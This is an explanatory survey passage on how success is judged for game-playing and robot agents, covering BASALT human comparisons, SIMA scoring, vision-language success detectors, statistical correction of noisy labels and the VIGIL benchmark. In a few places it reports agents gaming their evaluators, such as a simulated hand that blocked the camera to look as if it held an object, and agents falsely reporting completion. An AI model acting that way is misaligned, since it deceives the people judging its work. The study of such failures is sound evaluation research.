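MineExplorer's rules test Minecraft's internal state. For some goals, such as building an attractive house, that state contains little a rule can test, and most commercial games don't let researchers read their state at all. In the MineRL BASALT competition, people compared recordings of agents playing Minecraft. For SIMA, an agent that plays many games, Google DeepMind combined human raters with software that reads text on the screen.

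### Four tasks without a reward function

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed four tasks that are easy to describe in English and hard to define in code. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the wording for the 2022 contest, which comes to this:

- Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode once inside (3 minutes).
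- Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a "scenic picture" of it by ending the episode with the waterfall in view (5 minutes).
- Build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village (5 minutes).
- Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and give a brief tour of it (12 minutes).

Code could check parts of these tasks, such as the number of animals in the pen. BASALT uses human judges because the task descriptions also include words like "beautiful" and "style".

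In each task, the agent has to decide when to end the episode. Recordings of human players show that this decision alone would be an imperfect success label. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset released after the contest, includes nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks. An episode counts as a success if the player ended it by hand instead of dying or running out of time, and 95% of episodes pass. One passing episode lasted under two seconds, probably because the player pressed the key by mistake. In 67 other episodes, the player found a cave but carried on exploring, so these count as failures.

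### From pairs of recordings to a ranking

A BASALT judge watches two recordings of the same task, both from the same starting point, and picks the better one or calls a draw. The judge therefore does not have to give a half-built house an absolute score.

To turn such choices into scores, suppose that each agent has a score *s*, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*s*_A) / (exp(*s*_A) + exp(*s*_B)).

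Shah and colleagues suggest a formula of this kind for simulating judges while developing an agent. Rearranging it, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their wins. With invented results for three agents:

| Pair | Result | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 8 of 10 | ln(8/2) = 1.39 |
| B and C | B wins 6 of 10 | ln(6/4) = 0.41 |

A is therefore 1.79 points above C, and the formula predicts that judges would prefer A to C 86% of the time, although no judge has compared the two. Setting the average score to zero gives A a score of 1.06, B −0.33 and C −0.73.

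BASALT uses a more elaborate system called TrueSkill, which keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. A new result moves the estimate more when the uncertainty is high. To combine the four tasks, the organisers convert each task's scores with

(*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where *x* is an agent's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across agents. They then average or add up the results. The minimum of 1 prevents tiny differences from becoming large ones when all the agents behave alike.

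Agents A, B and C could all have failed every episode, and A would still score highest if judges liked its failures best. Something close to this happened on the house-building task in 2021. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report little progress on that task, and every team scored between −0.12 and 0.18. They also warn against comparing scores across years, because each score depends on which other agents took part. Even within 2021, the top three teams' overall scores were so close (0.67, 0.61 and 0.55) that a second round of judging might have reordered them.

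For reference, the 2022 contest included two expert players and an agent that acted at random. The experts averaged 2.43 and 2.17, GoUp (the winning team's agent) averaged 0.73, and the random agent averaged −1.35. GoUp scored far below the experts, but the scores don't measure how often it finished a task.

### What BEDD shows about cost and agreement

BEDD also contains the 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 contest, made by 65 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Collecting them cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per usable comparison. The workers had to pass a Minecraft quiz and justify each choice in writing. The organisers threw out another 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant justifications.

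The average comparison took about five minutes, although the organisers had expected 15. Comparisons for the house-building task took just over six minutes, including the written questions, though a single episode could last 12 minutes. Many episodes may have ended early, but the judges also may not have watched every recording in full.

BEDD reports much less about agreement, and its analysis gives no figure for how often two judges gave the same answer about the same pair. The share of draws, which ranged from 28% for caves to 44% for pens, is a poor substitute, since two judges who both call a draw agree. The share of draws in 2021 was 80%. Milani and colleagues note that agents had improved by 2022, but also that the fall may be due to the switch from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk. If so, the choice of judges can strongly affect how much difference they see between agents.

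The judges also answered specific questions about each pair, and their answers are more informative than the ranking. GoUp created waterfalls at nearly the same rate as the human players, but the judges rated its locations and pictures much lower. A yes-or-no check for a waterfall would have missed this difference. The random agent provides a rough check on the judges, because it should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village.

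### How SIMA scores an episode

SIMA stands for Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent. It receives a written instruction and the image on the screen, and acts through the keyboard and mouse. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, tested it on 1,485 tasks in three research environments and four commercial games. Training focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. They scored the tasks in three ways:

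| Method | Where | Example | Stricter conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Research environments | "Lift the green cube" | In many tasks, touching a distractor object means failure |
| On-screen text | Mainly *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim* | "Mine carbon" | Some tasks also require particular key or mouse actions |
| Human raters | Commercial games | "Take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay" | Irrelevant actions before the task mean failure |

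Typically five people rated each video, all of whom had played the game for at least 16 hours.

### What on-screen text can confirm

Many games print a message when the player collects something or enters an area. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into machine-readable text, can detect these messages cheaply and without human judgment. It works only for events that the game announces, so it covers few tasks in games with little text.

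The message also doesn't show what caused the event. Suppose a game prints "Wood" whenever wood enters the inventory, and an agent picks up a log already on the ground by walking over it. The success label is correct if the instruction was "collect wood", though the agent may have ignored the instruction, but it is a false positive if the instruction was "chop down a tree". Also requiring an axe swing would prevent this false positive, but the check would still pass an agent that swings at a rock and then walks over the log.

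Abi Raad and colleagues tested for lucky successes by training an agent that never received instructions. On a separate set of *No Man's Sky* tasks, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA. Instructions therefore made a real difference, but an agent could sometimes succeed just by behaving plausibly. Human judges scored this comparison under the strict rule about irrelevant actions. An OCR check without that rule might have counted more accidental successes.

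Giving an agent several different instructions from the same starting point, as Abi Raad and colleagues recommend, is a good safeguard against guessing. An agent that sees a knife, a carrot and a cutting board can guess what to do, but the same guess can't satisfy three conflicting instructions.

On the same *No Man's Sky* tasks, judges who didn't know they were watching people rated experienced human players successful only 60% of the time. Some players apparently failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu when told to recharge the mining beam. The 60% therefore measures how often people completed the task without unnecessary actions, a stricter standard than completing it.

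### SIMA 2 and a model that supplies rewards

*SIMA 2* (2025) introduces a successor to SIMA built on Google's Gemini model. Its evaluation keeps all three scoring methods, but the automatic checks now cover eight commercial games and are stricter. Where possible, the text must stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent that opens the right menu by accident and closes it at once no longer passes. Some tasks also limit how much the agent may do after finishing. An agent that stops has probably recognised that it is done, although stopping doesn't show how it completed the task. The original SIMA scores lower on these tests than on the old ones, so the success rates in the two papers aren't comparable.

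In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to experienced players who had the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and players failed some episodes because of inattention and system delays. The paper therefore also reports how the players did without time limits, as an approximate upper bound.

SIMA 2's improvement was similar on tasks scored by people and tasks scored automatically. This is reassuring because part of its training rewarded it for passing automatic checks. If it had mainly learned to exploit flaws in such checks, its scores should have improved less on the tasks people judged.

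For games outside the training set, the human baseline was much weaker. It consisted of people with general gaming experience who had never played the game, and counted only their first attempts because players learned the basics within two or three tasks. They succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% on 25 tasks in the Viking game *ASKA*. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds of MineDojo task it tried. These figures don't establish that it plays Minecraft as well as a typical Minecraft player, and the paper cautions against direct comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

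SIMA 2's later self-improvement did use rewards from a model. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The rubric covered both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, and the researchers had adjusted it to match human preferences on a small set of recordings. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts.

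On a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks, the agent at first scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter, and by the end it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average also passed that of experienced players. But the model that gave these scores had also supplied the rewards, which is the problem described earlier with MineCLIP. A separate test gives better evidence because its result doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. A person instructed the agent to progress through the game, and it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

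SIMA 2 also practised in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive video. Training in urban scenes raised its scores on most tasks in natural scenes that it hadn't trained on. A generated world has no inventory or list of objects that a success predicate could check, so these scores come entirely from the reward model.

SIMA 2 appears to be the latest version. Google DeepMind's site still listed it among its latest breakthroughs in October 2026, when Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the next world generator in *Genie 4*. The team of Minecraft agents that Faldor and colleagues ran that month belongs to a different line of work, since those agents wrote code instead of using a keyboard and mouse.

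### When a human label should be the reference

Human judgement should be the reference when the goal is to satisfy people. If judges find a waterfall beautiful, no hidden fact about it could show that they were wrong. Shah and colleagues accept even biased judgements in BASALT, because contestants are meant to aim for what the judges prefer. They add that a real application would need to check that the ratings reflect real-world value.

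Minecraft's state is enough to determine whether a pen contains two cows, but a judge sees only what the agent's camera showed. The house task asks for a tour so that all the walls and the roof are visible. Without one, a complete house can look the same as one with no back wall, so the judges' verdict partly measures how well the agent presents its work.

Using more judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If five such judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. But if the camera never showed a gap in the fence, all five are likely to make the same mistake, and their vote will look like strong evidence.

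Votes can also hide ambiguity in a task. One human player in the SIMA comparison was told to "mine oxygen" and entered an unnecessary scanning mode along the way. Raters could agree on what the recording showed and still disagree about whether the player had succeeded. Abi Raad and colleagues settled such cases with their rule against irrelevant actions, but they expected disagreement on the more ambiguous tasks to keep even a perfect player's success rate below 100%.

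An earlier DeepMind project, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), asked raters to mark the moment the agent first succeeded. If two raters mark different moments, or only one marks a moment at all, a reviewer can check the recording to see whether they disagree about what the agent did or about what the instruction meant.

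## From SuccessVQA to FailBench: vision-language models as success detectors

SIMA 2 trained on scores that a Gemini model gave to recordings of its attempts, and MCU uses another vision-language model, GPT-4o, as its judge. Robotics researchers also use such models as judges, to reward robots, filter training data and compare policies (the trained programs that choose a robot's actions). Much of the research measuring how often the models are wrong also comes from robotics.

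A researcher shows the model frames from a recording and asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the robot lift the block?", and the model's answer becomes the success label. The question can specify what counts as success, whereas MineCLIP could only score how well a clip matched a caption.

The answer can also be a probability. Language models assign a score *z* to every possible next word, so an evaluator can compare the scores for "yes" and "no":

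P(success) = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)).

Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a probability of 82%, which counts as a success at the usual threshold of 50%. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open detector for robot videos built on this principle, using the words "true" and "false".

### SuccessVQA and unfamiliar scenes

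Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, named the question format SuccessVQA, where VQA stands for visual question answering. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind model with three billion parameters, for each of three domains:

- A simulated house, where agents follow instructions such as "place the cactus left of the sofa".
- A real robot arm that inserts and removes gears of three sizes.
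- First-person videos of people doing everyday tasks, from a collection called Ego4D.

In the first two domains, people watched the recordings and marked whether and when the task succeeded. A majority vote settled disagreements. For Ego4D, Du and colleagues reused existing human annotations of the moment when an object changes state. They cut the house and gear recordings into clips of about seven seconds and gave Flamingo eight frames from each clip.

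Each episode then got one label based on its clip answers. A gear episode passed if the detector judged the first clip a failure and the last a success. A house episode passed if *any* clip did, so longer failed episodes are more likely to pass by mistake. If the detector wrongly passes 2% of clips, and its errors are independent, a failed episode of ten clips passes 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of the time.

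The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing and always giving the same answer both score 50%. The baselines are detectors that other teams had built for each domain.

| Test | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Purpose-built detector |
|---|---|---|
| House, familiar tasks | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| House, familiar tasks, new agents | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| House, new tasks and new agents | 59.3% | 49.9% |
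| Inserting the large gear, usual camera | 95.0% | 99.1% |
| Same, camera behind the basket | 89.7% | 50.9% |
| Same, extra objects in the basket | 90.6% | 71.8% |

Flamingo handled a new camera angle much better, beating the purpose-built detectors in five of the six gear tasks. Scores for the usual camera are inflated for both, because that test included the training episodes. Flamingo did worse on new tasks, scoring 59.3%, which is closer to guessing than to the roughly 88% that people achieve in the house, where disagreement between raters sets the limit. On Ego4D, Flamingo scored 99% on its training videos and 62% on new ones.

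A year later, *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024) tested transfer between two robot settings with the open model MiniGPT-4. After fine-tuning on 25 recordings of a robot arm sweeping a cloth across a table, the detector reached 95% accuracy on that task. Fine-tuning on 400 recordings from the Bridge collection instead gave only 52% on the same task, because the detector rejected 94% of the successes. Fine-tuning on both sets gave 90%, worse than the 25 sweeping recordings alone.

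Changes to the image, such as rotation and blur, lowered the score from 95% to 75%, while rewording the question lowered it by one point. The test was also easier than judging real failures, because Luo's "failures" were earlier frames from the same recordings. The detector had to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones, but did not have to recognise mistakes such as a dropped cup.

### FailBench: one detector, fourteen sources

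In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) ran 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. They kept the labels each source had assigned, but inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, which matters because a detector can learn to recognise how a failure was staged instead of the failure itself.

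Gemini 3 Flash has the best score, 0.77, which corresponds to roughly one wrong label in four. This is a macro average: Navasardyan and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy for each source and gave the sources equal weight, leaving out one that contains only failures. Pooling all the attempts instead puts the open model Gemma-4-31B first, with 0.76 against 0.74.

RoboFAC-7B, a detector trained specifically on robot failures, shows why balanced accuracy is useful. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of their test attempts were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On an even split of 60 attempts from the same source, RoboFAC-7B identified all 30 failures but only two of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

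The average also hides large differences between sources. Here are seven of them:

| Source | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate mistakes with a real arm | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Moving items between bins | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| One shared robot platform, many laboratories | 100 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Stacking, clipping and folding with low-cost arms | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
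| Varied tasks under human remote control | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Assembling small parts | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Some of the gaps are uncertain because the bin source contains only 13 successes. Still, Gemini's results on the first three sources would have been a poor predictor of its results on the last two.

All five detectors built for robot failures scored below the general-purpose models they came from, by 0.2 to 8.8 points. This fits Luo's result. Fine-tuning can help on recordings like those in the training set and hurt on others.

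The models in FailBench are well behind the best models of late 2026, but newer ones are similarly uneven. In Chen's test, GPT-6 Astra received four frames from each attempt and reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on 268 attempts by one type of low-cost arm and 77.8% on 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots. RoboJev, which received more frames and had trained on other recordings of the low-cost arm, scored 95.2% and 78.2%. Astra had no such training, so unfamiliarity with the robots can't fully explain its drop. The second set is probably harder to judge.

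### What the images leave out

In one FailBench attempt, a robot had to put grapes in a box. In one camera view, the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's fingers. Two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded.

A robot can also learn to produce this kind of illusion. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators couldn't easily judge depth from the picture, and the agent earned their approval. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene as depth cues. Human evaluators made this mistake, so a more capable vision model might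 make it too.

Contact is even harder to judge, because a gripper closed just beside a part can look the same as one holding it. No detector in FailBench scored above 0.60 on the assembly source. Four of the sources included force or sound recordings, which might have helped the detectors judge some of these cases, but the detectors received only images and the instruction.

Small displacements cause similar trouble. A peg that stops just short of its hole may differ from an inserted peg by only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore gave Gemini four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and had it draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. Judging only that region raised Gemini's macro average by 2.4 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 labels and made 160 correct ones wrong.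 The effect ranged from a gain of 10.7 points on one simulated source to a loss of 4.5 points on the bin source.

Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. With Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the crop rectangle scored 0.784, about the same as cropping (0.787) and above the full image (0.768). Enlarging the crop to the original frame size lost most of the gain.

Frames can also miss the decisive moment. Ten evenly spaced frames from a 45-second attempt are five seconds apart, so a one-second slip falls between them 80% of the time. On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev scored a random success above a random failure 89% of the time with its usual frames, but 78% with the final frame alone. Some tasks can't be judged without a starting image. If the instruction is to lower the heat under a kettle, a final frame showing the knob in the low range isn't enough, because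 the knob may have started even lower.

When the images are ambiguous, the models tend to answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of Gemma's written reasoning and found that it often identified the doubtful point but still passed the attempt. Its reasoning about one failed stacking attempt concluded: "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." They read the sample without a fixed protocol, so this is an impression, not a measured rate. They did measure the length of the reasoning and found that it was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, so having the model reason for longer would not obviously help.

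### Deciding what to look for

Some errors come more from the question than from the images. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,500 attempts at 65 household actions in simulated kitchens. GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly from the instruction and the final frames, matched the human labels on 86.1% of the attempts. A smaller model that wrote its success conditions from the instruction alone matched them on 82.5%. It sometimes added requirements, such as closing a cabinet door that had been open from the start.

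PROVE separates the choice of conditions from the check:

1. The model writes conditions for success from the instruction.
2. It revises them after looking at the starting scene and a picture of the target object.
3. It revises them again using an AI-generated image of how the finished scene might look.
4. It checks the conditions against the real final frames, without the generated image.

With the same small model, the second step raised agreement to 87.9% and the third to 96.8%. Two human annotators agreed on 95.4% of a sample, so the method was about as reliable as a second person. Showing the generated image again during the check reduced agreement to 90.4%, probably because that image shows only one of many valid outcomes. Most remaining errors were familiar ones, such as hidden contact and millimetre gaps. The results come from a single simulator.

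The simulator's own success predicates did much worse than either model, matching human judgments on 69.1% of attempts. For example, they counted an attempt as a success when the mug was lying on its side under a coffee dispenser, because they checked only the mug's position and whether the gripper had moved away.

### When error rates differ between policies

A detector with the same sensitivity and specificity on two policies narrows the measured gap between their success rates but keeps their order. With sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, true success rates of 40% and 50% are measured as 48% and 55%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7 because the detector multiplies it by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.7.

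Now suppose that the first policy's failures are harder to spot, so that specificity is 0.6 for that policy only. Its measured rate becomes

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.60,

and the worse policy wins by 60% to 55%. The order reverses as soon as its specificity falls below about 0.68.

Specificity can change in this way even if nobody trains a policy on the detector's judgments. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot placing a cube in a tray while a fixed vision-language model judged the result from a low camera. The robot learned only from successes that the simulator had confirmed, and its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among attempts that ended with the robot still holding the cube above the tray floor, the share that the model wrongly passed rose from 31.1% to 50.0%.

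The rim of the tray explains most of this, because it hid the gap under the cube when the robot held the cube below rim height. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 such failures and none of the 160 in which the cube was above the rim. As the policy improved, a larger share of its remaining failures were hidden in this way. Part of the shift came from how the researchers refitted the policy, since refitting without selecting successes raised the judge's error to 41.4%. The better policy failed so rarely that wrongly passed attempts of this type still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of the total. Its measured success rate was therefore less inflated, although the judge missed a larger share of its failures.

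Code can have the same problem on a larger scale. In the 6,500 attempts that people labelled for PROVE, all by one policy, the simulator's predicates passed 22% of the failures. Lyu and colleagues then ran four other policies from the same starting states. Their counts imply that the predicates passed about 80% of the Awomo-0.5I attempts that PROVE labelled failures. That policy's success rate was 86.8% according to the predicates and 46.3% according to PROVE. Another policy, RLDX-1, fell from second place to last under PROVE's labels. PROVE's labels are more credible, because people reviewed all 8,677 disagreements without knowing which label was which and sided with PROVE in 95.4% of them.

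Training on a detector's score can raise the success rate while adding errors that the rate doesn't reflect. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), such training increased how often a robot opened the correct drawer and how often it opened the wrong one, both in simulation and on a physical arm.

### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the first section's formula for the measured rate to find the true one. Write *m* for the measured rate, *p* for the true rate, *a* for sensitivity and *b* for specificity. The formula is then *m* = (*a* + *b* − 1) × *p* + (1 − *b*), and solving for *p* gives

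*p* = (*m* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

A measured rate of 48% gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.40, the true rate of the first policy in the original example. Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers.

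The correction relies on three assumptions:

- The detector is better than guessing, so that *a* + *b* is greater than 1. If the sum is only slightly greater, the division magnifies every error. With *a* + *b* − 1 = 0.2, a mistake of one point in *m* becomes five points in *p*.
- The human labels used to estimate *a* and *b* are correct and apply the same standard of success.
- The error rates are the same on the episodes being scored as on the labelled ones.

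The tray experiment shows how easily the last assumption fails when the policy changes. Suppose an evaluator measures a specificity of 0.8 on the second policy and uses it for both. The correction correctly adjusts the second policy's success rate from 55% to 50%. But it adjusts the first policy's from 60% to (0.60 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 57%, when the true rate is 40%, so the corrected ranking is still wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this error when several models share one calibration.

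Occasionally the result is absurd enough to expose the mistake. If we take the predicates' error rates from the human-labelled kitchen attempts and use them to correct Awomo-0.5I's measured rate, we get

(0.868 + 0.777 − 1) / (0.628 + 0.777 − 1) = 1.59,

a success rate of 159%. The invented policy's 57% would arouse no such suspicion.

### A small human-labelled sample

It is safer to have people label a random sample of each policy's own episodes and measure the detector's bias there. Suppose the detector passes 600 of 1,000 episodes by the first policy. People then label another 100 episodes chosen at random. The detector passes 60 of these, but people pass only 40. The estimate is

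0.60 + (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.40.

People can estimate the detector's bias from a sample of labelled episodes without knowing its sensitivity or specificity, or assuming that these are the same for another policy. The sample has to be random, because if people label only the episodes on which the detector was unsure, the bias they measure won't apply to the rest.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version:

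estimate = *λ* × (detector's rate on the unlabelled episodes) + average of (human label − *λ* × detector's label) on the labelled episodes.

The weight *λ* determines how much the detector counts. At *λ* = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at *λ* = 1 the formula is the one in the example. For any *λ* fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the detector is poor.

The 100 human labels alone would have given 40%. The detector adds precision by reducing the sampling error of a small sample. At a true rate of 40% and with the best choice of *λ*, the 1,100 episodes give about the same precision as 175 human labels if the detector's specificity is 0.8, and about 129 if it is 0.6. With *λ* = 1, the weaker detector would make the estimate slightly less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

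In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robot arms, using simulation instead of a detector. They paired each physical trial with a simulated trial of the same set-up, used the differences to correct the results of a much larger number of simulated trials, and needed 20–25% fewer physical trials for similar precision. In one case, the simulation was too unlike reality to help. The same formula could use a vision-language model's labels instead of simulation results. *X4Val* (2026) builds on this work with learned predictors.

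Other automatic evaluations compare their overall results with human-run ones but don't correct the labels. The results of *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests physical robots around the clock, closely match those of human-run evaluations. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that this comparison covers the whole system and doesn't isolate the accuracy of its success classifier.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replaces the physical trial with a generated video of what the robot would have done, which GPT-5 then judges. Across six policies, the predicted success rates correlated at 0.983 with the real ones. As with MCU's judge, the correlation is better evidence for the policies' ranking than for their exact success rates. A detector with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 for every policy would achieve a perfect correlation, yet it would report a 20% success rate for a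 policy that always fails and 90% for one that always succeeds.

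## VIGIL: completing a task and knowing that it is complete

Even a perfect success detector can give different labels depending on when the evaluator checks, as in the cow task when the agent drinks the milk. The evaluator can also require the agent to recognise that it has finished. VIGIL, a May 2026 benchmark of simulated household tasks, includes this requirement and reports separately how often agents complete a task and how often they also correctly report that they have completed it.

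### Four rules for one cup

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. It sets the cup down and lets go at 12.0 seconds, but at 12.6 seconds its forearm knocks the cup to the floor. The agent doesn't detect the fall. At 15 seconds it reports success, and the episode ends.

| What counts as success | Label |
|---|---|
| The cup is on the shelf at any moment | Success |
| The cup is on the shelf in the final state | Failure |
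| The cup stays on the shelf for one second | Failure |
| The agent declares completion while the cup is on the shelf | Failure |

Small changes would reverse some of these labels. A holding time of half a second would change the third to a success. If the agent had reported at 12.3 seconds, the episode would have ended before the accident, and the second and fourth would be successes too.

Researchers use all four rules. Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm tasks, counts a success if the object comes close enough to its goal at any point. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) describes this as less restrictive than checking at the end. *SOLE-R1* also counts success at any point and explicitly accepts brief successes, such as lifting an object for a moment. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a suite of factory tasks, checks its conditions at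 an end point fixed in advance. *Embodied Playground* (2026) requires books to stay correctly shelved for half a second and a solved Tower of Hanoi to stay stable for one second. Object-goal navigation uses the fourth rule when it requires the agent to take a stop action near the target.

Success also depends on when the episode ends. When *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) evaluates language models, an episode stops as soon as the checker reports success, so a recording of the cup episode would end before the fall. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) keeps the simulation running for 60 control steps after the robot's program finishes and usually checks the goal only then, so a badly balanced cup has time to fall. *Embodied Playground* gives no extra time after the agent calls "finish", so an agent that finishes too early fails even if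 the books would have stayed in place.

No single rule suits every task, because a bell needs to ring only once, while a cup on a shelf should stay there. *A Controlled Study* therefore lets a task mark some conditions as "once" and others as "hold for" a given time.

### Checking at every step

Counting an episode as a success if the detector reports one at any moment is risky when the detector makes mistakes, because every check is another chance for a false positive, like each extra clip in a long SuccessVQA episode. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check and 1,000 independent checks, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. An agent that never succeeds would therefore score about 63%, compared with 0.1% if the detector checked only once, at the end.

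Requiring two positive checks in a row would reduce the 63% to about 0.1%, but only if the errors are independent. In video they usually aren't, because a misleading view tends to last for many frames. If each error lasted for 50 checks, 1,000 checks would give only about 20 independent chances for an error. The risk under the any-moment rule would then be about 2%, and requiring two positives in a row would hardly reduce it.

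Even a success predicate that never misreads the state can report success for a state that doesn't last. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for testing robots against timed conditions, measured how common this is for one robot policy on a task with two mugs. The researchers reran the 47 attempts that the benchmark had counted as successes and let the robot continue for one second after the goal was first met. The goal held for the whole second in only 16. In one of the others, a mug touched the plate while the gripper still held it, and the robot then lifted the mug again by 26.5 mm.

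The other 31 attempts were not necessarily failures. A robot that lifts the mug again may put it down properly two seconds later, and the rerun was too short to show that. But the original label would be the same if the robot carried the mug away.

*OpenRUA*, in which coding agents control simulated robots, is a current example of the any-moment rule. With Claude Opus 5, the goal held at some point in 99.0% of episodes on CaP-Bench and 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO, two suites of robot-arm tasks. An episode can last 500 agent turns, with no separate limit on simulation steps, so the agent has plenty of time to reach a passing state and then spoil it. The evaluator already records the first successful step, so checking the final state as well would take little extra work and would show how many successes last.

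The agent in *OpenRUA* never sees the evaluator's verdict and has to decide for itself when to stop. Some of the systems in the same comparison can query the evaluator's success predicate while they work, which a robot in a real kitchen could not do. One of them, Harness VLA, scored 82.4% on LIBERO-PRO with this help.

Deciding when to stop is harder if the agent doesn't know the exact criterion. In 14 of *OpenRUA*'s failed episodes, the agent pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the predicate required more than 140 mm. Most people would say a drawer pulled out 136 mm is open. *OpenRUA* attributes 79 of the 413 failures it analysed to a criterion missing from the instruction, and another 19 to a predicate that contradicted the instruction.

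### How VIGIL separates completion from reporting

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) introduced VIGIL because a single success rate does not distinguish an agent that never turned on a lamp from one that turned it on without realising. The benchmark has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, 125 for each of eight kinds of task. The simplest is to click on a named object. Others involve searching for an object, moving it into a container or clearing an obstacle first.

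At each step, the agent receives one first-person colour image. It can move, look up or down, interact with whatever is at a chosen pixel, or submit a report. The simulator gives no feedback on whether an action worked, so the agent has to look at a lamp to learn whether it is on. With such feedback, an agent could write a correct report just by repeating it.

An episode ends when the agent submits a report, runs out of steps (the limit is 5 to 40, depending on the task) or makes too many invalid actions. The report includes one of eight fixed labels, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed", which code compares with the hidden state. VIGIL then calculates two scores:

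- World completion, *W*, is 1 if the goal holds when the episode ends.
- Benchmark success, *B*, is 1 if the goal holds and the agent's last action was a report that matches the hidden state.

*B* can therefore never exceed *W*. The cup episode would score 0 on both. Search tasks are the one exception to the final-state rule, because *W* stays at 1 once the target has come into view, even if the agent then turns away.

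The two scores and the report together distinguish four outcomes, shown here for a lamp that the agent has to turn on:

| Outcome | What happens | *W* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | The lamp is on and the agent reports success | 1 | 1 |
| Post-attainment drift | The lamp is on, but the agent carries on until its steps run out | 1 | 0 |
| Unsupported commitment | The lamp is off and the agent reports success | 0 | 0 |
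| Missed execution | The lamp is off and the agent doesn't claim otherwise | 0 | 0 |

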